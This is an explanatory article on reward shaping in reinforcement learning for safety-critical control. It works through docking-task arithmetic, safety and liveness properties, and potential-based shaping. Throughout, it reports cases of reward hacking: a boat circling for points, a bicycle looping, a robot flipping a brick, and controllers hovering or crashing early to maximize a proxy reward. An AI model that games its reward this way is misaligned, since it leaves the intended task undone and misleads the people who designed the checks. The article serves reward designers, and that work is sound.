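# Shaped rewards and task completion in safety-critical control

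## What the controller is paid for and what counts as finishing

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much numerical reward as possible. Engineers and researchers have applied it to driving, power grids, robots and simulated medical treatment, where a wrong action can damage equipment or injure people. The goal in such tasks (docking a vehicle, arriving at an address, restoring electricity) usually comes late in an attempt, and an untrained controller almost never reaches it. Designers therefore often add rewards at every step for making legal moves, staying stable and avoiding hazards. These step rewards are proxies for the goal, and a controller can collect many of them without ever finishing the task. Conversely, if designers reward progress too heavily, a controller may do harm on the way to the goal.

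### States, actions, rewards and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each discrete time step, the controller receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and selects an *action*. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the controller chooses an action in each state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, calls the resulting sequence of states and actions a *trajectory*. "Markov" means that the state is assumed to contain everything from the past that affects the future.

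Many tasks are divided into separate attempts, or *episodes*. An episode ends when the process enters a terminal state, for instance because the vehicle has docked, crashed or run out of time. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, models the end of an episode as a state that leads only back to itself and yields zero reward, so the controller receives no further reward from that episode.

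The *return* is the sum of the rewards collected over one attempt that lasts T steps:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

In a task with no natural end this sum can grow without limit, so designers often weight later rewards less, using a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, the hundredth reward in the sequence is multiplied by 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100 after discounting. Training searches for a policy that maximizes the expected return, which is the return averaged over chance outcomes.

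The discount factor can change which behaviour is best. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a short corridor with a reward of 1 at one end and nothing elsewhere. With γ = 0, only the cell next to the goal has any value. With γ = 1, a step away from the goal can be worth as much as a step towards it, because the controller can always turn round and arrive later. With γ = 0.9, the shortest route is best. Sutton and Barto's chapter includes a related exercise in which a robot receives +1 for escaping from a maze and zero otherwise, with no discounting. The robot does not improve even after long training, because an escape after ten steps scores the same as one after ten thousand. Designers more often give a reward of −1 for every step before the escape, so that faster escapes score higher.

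### The true objective, the completion criterion and the shaping reward

People who write about rewards often merge three things that differ in practice. The first, the *true objective*, is what the designers want, which is for the task to be done with harms and other downsides weighed as they would weigh them. For driving, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. The paper treats the objective as a score for a whole trajectory and rates a policy by the average score of the trajectories it produces.

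The *completion criterion* is narrower. It is a test of whether the task was done, applied to a whole attempt. A vehicle that rams its docking port and latches on passes the test but does badly on the true objective. A designer can't always tell from the final state whether the task was done. Murphy gives the example of an instruction in the video game Minecraft to shear a sheep for its wool, where a single state or change of state may not show whether the player has done it.

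A *shaping reward* is an extra reward that designers add to guide learning and that is not part of the true objective. In Murphy's notation, the controller trains on r′ = r + F, where r is the original reward and F is the shaping reward. A *proxy reward* is any reward that designers use in training in place of the true objective.

Whether a reward term counts as shaping depends on why the designers include it. Sutton and Barto's chapter describes a robot arm that earns +1 for each object it picks up and places, and receives a small penalty at each step for jerky motion. The penalty belongs to the true objective if jerks wear out the joints and the owner would pay to avoid that, but it is shaping if the designers merely expect smooth arms to learn faster. Knox and colleagues find this distinction hard to make in driving, because researchers have not agreed on a statement of the true objective.

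The textbook advice is to reward the outcome and leave the method to the learner. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might capture them even when doing so loses the game. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and learns to touch it, let go and touch it again. Both are examples of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high proxy reward through behaviour that does badly on the true objective.

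### Why designers shape anyway

The advice is hard to follow because a reward for completion alone is usually *sparse*, meaning that it separates good attempts from bad ones only at completion. Suppose an untrained policy docks by luck once in 10,000 attempts. The chance of at least one docking in the first 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. In the other 90% of cases, every attempt scores zero, so the scores give the learning algorithm no basis for ranking policies. A *dense* reward removes that obstacle by giving differing feedback at most steps. For example, a reward for steadiness increases as the vehicle wobbles less, even if it has never docked.

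Even after a success, the learner must work out which actions earned the reward, a problem called *credit assignment*. A docking after 150 steps gives one reward for 150 decisions, some of them useful, some irrelevant and some mistakes that later actions repaired. Knox and colleagues point out that much of the value of a drive depends on whether the car arrives, which makes it difficult to credit particular behaviour over the minutes or hours before. They say this is part of why naive shaping is so tempting. They also describe how it misleads designers. Learning speeds up and the designer sees an improvement, but the new reward ranks policies in a different order, which lowers the best performance that training could reach.

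Designers can instead put prior knowledge into the initial policy or value estimates, as Sutton and Barto recommend, or use potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the best policies unchanged.

### Safety and liveness

The theory of program correctness distinguishes precisely between behaving acceptably along the way and getting to the end. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, separated two types of property that a correct program must have. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, for example that a program never stops with a wrong answer. A *liveness property* states that something must happen, for example that the program eventually stops. A program that runs forever satisfies the first example but not the second, because it never stops.

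"Safety" in this sense covers any prohibition. A rule against illegal moves is a safety property even where an illegal move would hurt nobody.

The definitions stayed informal for some years. As Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalls, a rigorous version of safety followed in 1984 and one of liveness in 1985. The second came from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, who model an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops simply repeats its last state) and a property P as a set of such sequences. Their two definitions amount to this:

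- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has some finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that lies in P.

Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, explain the contrast with an imaginary monitor that watches an execution one observation at a time and tracks which verdicts remain possible. Suppose the property is "the vehicle never touches an obstacle" and the vehicle clips a mast at step 37. The monitor can then rule out "satisfied", because nothing the vehicle does later can undo the contact. If the property is instead "the vehicle eventually docks", the monitor cannot rule out "satisfied" even after ten thousand steps of hovering, or any other finite number, because the vehicle might still dock on the next step. An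 empty fuel tank might settle the matter in practice, but that inference relies on knowledge of the vehicle, and the definition allows every sequence of states, including those the engine could not produce. The monitor can confirm a docking as soon as it happens, but it can never confirm that the vehicle will fail to dock.

Most real tasks combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In their construction, the safety part of "dock, and touch no obstacle before then" is the smallest safety property that contains it, "touch no obstacle before docking", which a vehicle can satisfy without ever docking. The only attempts that satisfy the safety part but fail the task are those in which the vehicle avoids obstacles forever and never docks. The liveness part excludes exactly these attempts, so a designer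 who enforces only the safety part permits all of them.

Control engineers draw a similar distinction between safety and liveness. In *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, Reis and Aguiar (2024) treat safety as staying inside a set of safe states and liveness as converging to the desired ones.

### Why step rewards suit safety better than completion

A step reward normally depends on the current state, the action and the next state, which suits safety properties well. Lamport notes that one can express any safety property as an *invariant*, a formula that is true in every state, by adding variables that record what has happened so far. A reward function can check the invariant at each step and give a reward while it holds or a penalty at the step where it fails.

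Failure to complete a task, such as docking a vehicle, does not happen at any particular step, so the designer has nowhere to attach a penalty. The designer can only reward success, which an untrained controller rarely achieves.

Two standard test problems show the difference. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write them in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds always or eventually. Cart-Pole, in which a moving cart must balance a pole, becomes "always up". Mountain-Car, in which a car must reach a goal, becomes "eventually at the goal". A reward of +1 for every step without a fall works well for Cart-Pole, because the return counts the steps until the fall and the designer wants more steps. If a designer used the same scheme for Mountain-Car and gave +1 for every step the car stayed on the track,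 a parked car would receive the full reward.

Discounting does not remove the gap between reward and task completion. Boker and colleagues prove that any false claim that a discounted sum is at least, or at most, a given value can be refuted by observing finitely many steps. If the reward per step is at most 1 and γ = 0.99, everything after the first 1,000 steps adds at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ × 100, or about 0.004, to the return. The return is nearly fixed by then, but whether the controller eventually docks is still undecided, and docking at step 5,000 would hardly change the return.

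This asymmetry concerns what an observer can see, and it does not make safety easy to learn. Yang and colleagues prove that if an objective requires an unlimited horizon, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after finitely many interactions with an unknown environment. This applies to both "never reach this state" and "eventually reach that one", because the decisive event may be so rare that no fixed amount of experience is sure to include it.

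### What a deadline changes

The word "eventually" sets no limit on the wait. According to *From Liveness to Promptness*, designers tend to read it as shorthand for a bounded wait of unspecified length, and often reject a system if they cannot bound its delay. Henzinger (1992) observes in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a requirement for something good to happen within a certain time has many characteristics of safety.

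Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a delivery robot that crosses a bridge from which people sometimes fall into the water. Whether safety constraints can enforce a duty to rescue them depends on what happens if the robot neglects them. If they drown after a short time, the designers can penalize each drowning, so that neglect registers as a violation (though Dargasz doubts that "constraint" is the right name for a duty to rescue). If they cannot climb out but never drown, no finite period of neglect violates the duty, so safety constraints alone cannot enforce it.

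Whether a vehicle docks within 200 steps can likewise be determined by step 200, so this objective belongs to the class for which Yang and colleagues prove that learning guarantees are possible. The state must then include the clock, since a position that leaves enough time to dock at step 10 may not at step 190. The deadline makes failure checkable, but the reward remains as sparse as before. A vehicle that needs 20 steps to dock can wait at its starting point until step 180 and still meet the deadline, so waiting violates nothing for most of the attempt.

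### A docking task

Knox and colleagues consider it a warning sign when a published paper doesn't describe its reward function, termination conditions, discount factor or time step length. A small docking task needs only a few such details.

| Element | Value |
|---|---|
| Task | A vehicle must dock at a port |
| Steps needed to dock | 20 |
| Time limit | 200 steps, after which the episode ends |
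| Step reward | 0.5 for each step that is legal, stable and clear of obstacles |
| Reward for docking | A single bonus B; docking ends the episode |
| Discount factor | 1 (no discounting), unless stated otherwise |
| Completion criterion | The vehicle has docked by step 200 |
| True objective | A prompt docking, without damage or injury |

The step reward depends only on safety properties, which an observer can check at every step. It is a shaping reward, since nobody wants legal and stable steps for their own sake. The designers do care about collisions, and a penalty for each collision would measure those directly. A reward for each collision-free step instead grows with the length of the attempt. For pole-balancing, Sutton and Barto's chapter offers +1 per step without failure and −1 on failure as alternative formulations, and under both the best policy is to keep the pole up as long as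 possible. A docking attempt, however, is supposed to end. The designers still have to choose B, and their choice determines whether a vehicle that docks at step 20 receives more or less reward than one that hovers beside the port until step 200.

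## When collecting step rewards pays better than finishing

A vehicle that hovers beside the port until the time limit collects 200 step rewards of 0.5, for a return of 100. A vehicle that docks at step 20 collects 20 step rewards and the bonus B, for a return of 10 + B. Docking earns more than hovering only if B exceeds 90. With a step reward c, a time limit of T steps and a docking time of n steps, the bonus must exceed c(T − n), the reward the vehicle gives up by ending the attempt early. If the designers double the time limit to 400 steps, perhaps to give an untrained policy more chances to dock by luck, the threshold rises from 90 to 190.

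Even a bonus above 90 does not make prompt docking the best policy, because the vehicle has a third option.

| Behaviour | Return without discounting | With B = 60 | With B = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover until step 200, never dock | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dock at step 20 | 10 + B | 70 | 130 |
| Hover, then dock at step 200 | 100 + B | 160 | 220 |

Docking at the last moment earns 90 more reward than docking at step 20, whatever the size of the bonus. This late docking meets the completion criterion but does poorly on the true objective of docking promptly. A policy without a clock in its state can hardly time its approach that precisely, so the threshold of 90 is the one that matters for it.

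### The break-even bonus with discounting

Now remove the time limit and set the discount factor γ to 0.99. A vehicle that hovers forever earns

0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50

A vehicle that docks after n steps earns the first n terms of this series and then the bonus, which counts for γⁿB if it arrives just after the last step reward. The terms it misses add up to γⁿ × 50, so its return is

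G = 50 − γⁿ × 50 + γⁿB = 50 + γⁿ(B − 50)

This is more than 50 exactly when B is more than 50, however long docking takes. The steps before docking earn the same in both cases and cancel out. At the moment of docking, the vehicle exchanges a future stream of step rewards worth 50 for a single payment of B. (If the bonus arrives together with the last step reward, the threshold is 49.5.)

The formula also shows that, with discounting, a large enough bonus makes prompt docking the best policy. With B = 60, docking at step 20 returns 58.2 and docking at step 200 returns 51.3. With B = 40, docking at those steps returns 41.8 and 48.7, both less than the 50 from never docking.

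The threshold is very sensitive to the discount factor, rising from 5 at γ = 0.9 to 500 at γ = 0.999. If a designer sets the bonus to 60 at γ = 0.99 and later raises γ to 0.999 to give distant rewards more weight, hovering becomes the best policy even though the reward function hasn't changed.

### Adding the risk of a crash

Return to the undiscounted task with its 200-step limit, and suppose that one docking attempt in ten ends in a crash at the port that costs 100, while hovering carries no risk. An attempt to dock at step 20 then has an expected return of

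10 + 0.9B − 0.1 × 100 = 0.9B

The bonus B must exceed about 111 for an attempt to earn more on average than the 100 from hovering. The risk of crashing raises this threshold because a crash incurs a penalty and forfeits the bonus. If half of all attempts ended in a crash, B would have to exceed 280.

A very large bonus can stop the hovering but make the controller reckless. With B = 1,000, attempting to dock beats hovering as long as the chance of a crash is below about 83%. Few owners of a real vehicle would accept a risk that high.

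A penalty for not finishing works much like a bonus for finishing. In *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024), a policy decides at each step whether to call a computationally demanding simulator. It receives −1 for each call and zero otherwise, so it could get a perfect score by never calling the simulator and never solving the problem. The paper therefore adds a final penalty of −(L − l) − 1 to every unfinished episode, where L is the maximum number of calls and l is the number made. Every unfinished episode then totals −L − 1, one below the worst possible finished episode. In the docking task, a penalty of more than 90 for being undocked at step 200 would make docking at step 20 better than hovering, but docking at the last moment would still score higher than docking at step 20.

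### Waiting for the step reward

Robotics has similar problems to hovering. In *Sight Over Site* (2025), researchers trained a robot to find a position from which it could inspect a target, and part of its reward at each step depended on whether it faced the target. The robot exploited this by standing still and facing the target. *Dejavu* (2025) describes a similar risk for robots that earn reward when their current view resembles one retrieved from past experience. Such a robot can collect reward by finding a similar-looking pose and vibrating in place. The researchers added separate terms for progress, motion, idling and time. They kept the dense reward because training on task success alone gave a lower average success rate.

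A controller may also wait when every step is penalized, as long as waiting is penalized less than moving. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers simulated pedestrians that are penalized for the energy they use. Suppose the penalty is 1 unit per second for standing and 60 units for the whole walk to the goal. With a time limit of 50 seconds, standing still incurs the smaller penalty, but with a limit of 100 seconds, walking does. A longer limit therefore favors reaching the goal here, whereas in the docking task it makes hovering more attractive.

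The crowd researchers propose a final penalty for pedestrians that have not arrived. One version uses a pedestrian's past speed towards the goal to estimate how much more energy it would use to get there. If the pedestrian has walked away from the goal, this speed is negative and would turn the penalty into a reward, so the researchers set the estimated speed to at least 0.1 metres per second.

An agent can also wait by repeating whole manoeuvres. In *From Orbit Matching to Docking*, Storey-Matsutani, Zlotnik and colleagues (2026) trained five spacecraft controllers for successive phases of a rendezvous, along with a manager policy that chooses among them. Their reward includes a penalty that stops the manager from repeatedly choosing a controller whose phase is already complete.

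### Collecting the same progress again

Rewarding progress instead of safe steps removes the incentive to hover but may encourage the vehicle to move back and forth. Suppose it moves one metre per step and earns 1 for each metre towards the port and nothing for each metre away. A direct approach from 20 metres earns 20 plus the docking reward, B. Alternating one metre forward and one metre back for 200 steps earns 100, so docking directly earns more only if B exceeds 80.

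The classic case comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, who wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they paid the agent for getting closer to the goal and charged it nothing for moving away. In a passage that Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes, they report that the bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Part of each circle brought the bicycle closer to the goal and earned reward, and the rest cost nothing. (Some later accounts, including Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, have the bicycle circling the goal.)

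Klassen illustrates the problem with a short row of states in which every step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so every round trip earns 1. With no discounting and no time limit, increasing the goal reward does not help, since the agent can always make one more round trip before collecting it.

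If the agent lost as much reward for moving away from the goal as it gained for moving toward it, looping back and forth would produce no net reward. Potential-based shaping provides this kind of balance, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace well-known shaping failures to rewards that lack it.

One-sided progress rewards remain in use, and they do not always cause loops. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal between two pillars. One term rewards the arm for moving closer to the goal but does not penalize it for moving away, so that it can make detours. The arm also receives a penalty equal to its remaining distance to the goal at every step, which discourages lingering, and a bonus on arrival. In Hao's tests, policies trained with an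 added penalty for coming close to the pillars reached the goal without a collision in more than 88% of attempts. Whether a loop increases the total reward depends on the sum of all the terms around it, so a designer has to check the whole reward.

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They wanted it to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. They trained it on the game's own score, which increases when the boat hits targets along the route, and assumed that this would reflect success in the race. The agent instead learned to turn in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

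Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show that a small misplaced reward can keep an agent from finishing. In the first state, where the agent spends most of its time, the reward is 0, and an attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε. The second is a way-station with a reward of −1 per visit, where the agent can stay indefinitely. The third is the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the first state. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that keeps moving earns about 0.97 per step on average. If the designer mistakenly sets the way-station's reward to 5, a twentieth of the goal's, staying there earns 5 per step under this proxy, while continuing to the goal earns only about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward averages −1 per step, the lowest possible.

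Their theorem concerns proxies that mix the reward of a state with its value, meaning the future reward it leads to. For any fixed proportion of value in the mixture, if M is large enough and ε small enough, the best policy for the proxy is the worst for the true reward. They prove this only for the three-state example, but they suggest that other tasks should be vulnerable when the goal gives a large reward but cannot be revisited often, and some useful state on the way is easy to revisit. Docking meets both conditions, since a vehicle can dock only once per attempt but can hover by the port at every step.

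Marklund and colleagues cite Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) as evidence that the pattern occurs in trained agents. The agents were trained on rewards learned from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped and missed.

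### Reaching a milestone by the wrong route

Rewarding each milestone only once prevents the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that a one-time bonus can still change which attempts score best. The test for the milestone may also accept something the designer did not intend.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. Since random movement almost never produces a stack, they added a reward for grasping the first brick. In one version they calculated this reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the agent learned to flip the brick over. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the reward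 depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which the agent could raise by turning the brick upside down without lifting it.

Popov and colleagues eventually counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, reasoning that it could be that high only if the arm was holding it. Whether such a test is sound depends on where the designer measures the height. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller description of a stacked brick would also require its top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. These conditions are easy to leave out because they are obvious to people.

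An agent can also reach a milestone in a way that doesn't help it finish the task. Popov and colleagues found that their rewards for reaching and grasping sometimes led the arm to grip the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. The grip met the designers' criteria for that stage, but those criteria didn't include everything the next stage needed.

### Ending the attempt early

Designers often penalize every step so that the controller finishes quickly. If failure also ends the episode, the controller can avoid further penalties by failing. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, a crash adds a penalty of 10, and the goal is 20 steps away with no reward for arrival. Reaching the goal returns −20 and crashing on the first step returns −11, so crashing is the better policy. To make reaching the goal the better policy, the designer must raise the crash penalty above 19 or reward arrival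 with more than 9. If the goal is 50 steps away, the crash penalty must exceed 49.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version of this for an idealized agent that knows its environment and maximizes expected reward. The agent avoids actions that lead to certain death if all rewards are non-negative, but seeks immediate death if all rewards are negative and bounded. Death stops all reward, so its value stays at zero when a designer moves the other rewards up or down.

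In the docking task, subtracting 1 from every step reward changes it from +0.5 to −0.5. Hovering then returns −100, so it is no longer attractive. But with no bonus, docking returns −10, and crashing on the first step returns more than that if the crash penalty is less than 9.5. In a task that never ends, the same subtraction would lower every policy's return equally, so their ranking would not change.

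In spacecraft guidance, Storey-Matsutani and colleagues warn that penalizing distance or orbital error at each step can encourage the agent to end the episode quickly, especially at long range, where the error is large. They instead reward the change in error from one step to the next. Hao also penalizes a robot arm at every step, but an episode ends only when the arm reaches the goal or after 100 steps, so the arm cannot escape further penalties by hitting a pillar.

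A designer can check before training whether a reward favors collecting step rewards over finishing the task. In the docking task from *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024), the agent receives -0.01 per step, +1 for docking and -1 for crashing into the other spacecraft. On these terms alone, docking scores higher than crashing as long as it takes less than 200 steps longer, and it always scores higher than hovering until the time limit. The full reward also rewards closing the distance and penalizes fuel use, so a complete check would have to include those terms.

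### Bad rewards and incomplete learning

A trained controller may fail to finish because the reward is bad, or because the learning algorithm settled on a *local optimum* despite a good reward. A local optimum is a policy that small changes make worse, although a very different policy would earn more. To tell which happened, a designer can compare the controller's return with that of the best attempt that does the task properly. The reward is at fault if the controller earns more, whereas a controller that earns less has not found the best policy for its reward.

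By this test the boat had a bad reward, since OpenAI reports that it scored higher in the lagoon than it could have by completing the course normally. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues show how a bad reward affects training. Their agent had to cross a 20 × 20 grid from the top left to the bottom right, and it received a reward of 1 for every move right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes, the agent got worse at reaching the goal as it learned that it could go back and collect the reward again, a habit that further training could only strengthen.

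The same researchers added a comparable reward to Cart-Pole, where it did much less damage because a loop that keeps the pole up also accomplishes the task. The reward was still slightly wrong, because the agent earned it by moving the cart in the direction the pole leaned, and an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would have earned nothing extra.

Popov and colleagues trained a robot arm that learned only part of its task. One of their reward functions gave 0.125 per step for reaching the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. The arm learned to grasp but never progressed further, even though the reward clearly favoured stacking. Holding the brick for all 150 steps of an episode could earn at most 37.5, whereas successful stacking policies earned over 100. In another version, the arm did not stack because it would lose the grasping reward before it received the stacking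 reward. If that gap lasted four steps, the arm would lose 1 in total and recover it within two steps of completing the stack, but a learner that has never completed a stack has only experienced the loss.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) applies a similar comparison to agents that earn extra reward for keeping simulated needs satisfied. The researchers derived an upper limit on this extra reward and calculated the total return of successful attempts in 200 layouts of each environment. They concluded that abandoning the task was not the best policy under the reward they used.

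A step penalty can produce the same kind of trap. If the crash penalty in the earlier example rises from 10 to 30, reaching the goal still returns −20 and crashing on the first step returns −31, so reaching the goal correctly scores higher. But a controller that has not yet found the goal may wander until a 200-step limit and receive −200. An early crash scores much better than that, and once the controller crashes every time, it no longer explores far enough to find the goal.

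The two diagnoses require different fixes. Popov and colleagues kept their rewards unchanged and began some episodes with the brick already in the gripper. Some controllers then learned the full task, even when only grasping and stacking were rewarded. Starting the boat near the finish line would not have helped, because finishing would still have earned less reward than circling.

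## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell, a vehicle that earns reward for approaching the port loses it again for moving away. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds the discounted change in that score to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential can be any function of the state, such as closeness to the port. Their theorem shows that the same policies are optimal with and without the added reward. This holds even if the potential is misleading, though learning may then be slower.

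### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Suppose an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. Its first two shaping rewards, with the second discounted by γ, are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁))

The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. The third reward cancels the term in Φ(s₂), and this continues to the end of the attempt, so only the first and last potentials remain:

total shaping reward = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

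If the attempt never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The total is then −Φ(s₀), whatever the vehicle did. Every policy's return from a given start changes by this same amount, so the differences between their returns, and so their ranking, stay the same. As Klassen notes, near-optimal policies therefore remain near-optimal.

### Distance to the port as a potential

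If the potential Φ is minus the distance to the port in metres and γ = 1, a one-metre step towards the port earns a shaping reward of 1, a one-metre step away earns −1, and standing still earns 0. A closed loop also earns 0 in total, because it starts and ends in the same state and Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0.

The same change repairs Klassen's row of states, where a bonus of 3 for each forward step made every round trip earn 1. The potential now rises by 3 from each state to the next, so a forward step earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a backward step earns −1 − 3 = −4. A round trip loses 2, as it did without shaping.

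With discounting, shaping can give a vehicle a positive reward at every step for standing still without favouring that behaviour overall. At 10 metres from the port with γ = 0.99, a stationary vehicle receives 0.99 × (−10) − (−10) = 0.1 per step. If it waits forever, the discounted sum of these rewards is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, which is the constant −Φ(s₀) that every policy receives.

| Behaviour from 10 metres, γ = 0.99 | First shaping reward | Discounted total |
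|---|---|---|
| Wait forever | 0.10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the port | 1.09 | 10 |
| Alternate one metre forward and one back forever | 1.09 | 10 |

One step forward and one back earns about 0.199 in shaping reward after discounting, the same as standing still for two steps. A loop can therefore earn some shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) thus corrects the common claim that a loop never earns any.

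### What the necessity result covers

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if a shaping reward cannot be written as the discounted change in a potential, then in some task adding it makes the best policy one that was worse under the original reward. A designer who knows nothing about how the environment behaves therefore can't be sure that any other form of added reward will leave the best policy unchanged.

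Some other shaping rewards also do no harm, as Hao's one-sided progress reward shows. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that whether a shaping reward does harm depends on how it interacts with the transition probabilities. In a task that never ends, for example, a shaping reward is harmless if its average over the possible next states is the same for every state and action. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can look for such rewards, but may have to start again if the environment changes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem by characterising all reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

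### Every ending needs zero potential

When an attempt ends, as most do, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish. Its value depends on where and when the attempt ends, which depends on the policy.

Grześ gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no true reward but a potential of 1,000. From a state with zero potential and with γ = 0.99, the shaped reward is 109.9 for entering the first and 990 for entering the second, so the controller learns to prefer the second. The same happens for any γ above about 0.1.

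The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an attempt ends. The last step then cancels any net rise or fall in potential along the way. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, but that fails because the same imbalance can arise one step before the end.

A time-out also counts as an ending, so the potential should be zero there too. Suppose a vehicle starts 20 metres from the port, its potential is 20 minus its distance in metres, there is no discounting, and the only true reward is a bonus of 10 for docking. With the potential set to zero at the port, a vehicle that docks receives a total of 10. If the designers don't also set the potential to zero at the time-out, a vehicle that hovers one metre away until time runs out at step 200 keeps the 19 it gained on the approach, which is more than it would get for docking. If they do, the last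 step subtracts 19 and hovering earns a total of zero. The position one metre from the port still has a potential of 19 whenever the attempt continues past it.

The rule also explains the break-even bonus for docking. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1). With γ = 0.99, the docking task's step reward of 0.5 is equivalent to a potential of −50 in every state. This reward would be harmless in a task without an end, but docking ends the attempt. With zero potential at the port, the final step should earn 0 − (−50) = 50 instead of 0.5. The missing 49.5 is the break-even bonus for a vehicle that receives its bonus together with the last step reward. To restore the original ranking, the designers would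 have to add 49.5 at every ending, including crashes and time-outs, so that ending an attempt carries no penalty in itself.

### The original reward must already be right

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies, including any mistakes in it. Suppose the designers keep the step reward of 0.5 in the undiscounted docking task and add a potential equal to minus the distance to the dock, set to zero whenever an attempt ends. Every attempt that starts 20 metres away then returns 20 more than before. Hovering returns 120 and docking at step 20 returns 30 + B, so the bonus B must still exceed 90 for docking to be better. For the same reason, a potential based on progress around the course would not have made finishing the race the best policy for the CoastRunners boat.

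A potential also cannot replace a missing penalty. If the designers forget to penalize collisions, assigning a low potential to states near obstacles may steer the vehicle away from them early in training. But the vehicle recovers the lost potential when it moves away or the attempt ends, so a policy that hits obstacles ranks as high as it would without shaping. Similarly, Müller and Kudenko point out that potential-based shaping cannot create a preference for reaching the goal if doing so earns no more than ending an attempt elsewhere.

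### Shaping as an initial guess

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that stores an estimate, called a Q-value, of the future return from taking each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners. One receives a potential-based shaping reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), when it moves from state s to state s′. The other receives no shaping reward, but its initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. Wiewiora proved that both learners change their Q-values by the same amounts throughout training if they have the same experiences. This is because each update adds the discounted Q-value of the next state and subtracts the Q-value of the current one, so the second learner's higher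 initial Q-values also contribute γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The Q-values of the two learners always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that chooses actions by the differences between Q-values therefore gives both learners the same action probabilities. Such rules include always taking the action with the highest Q-value and the two most popular ways of adding random exploration.

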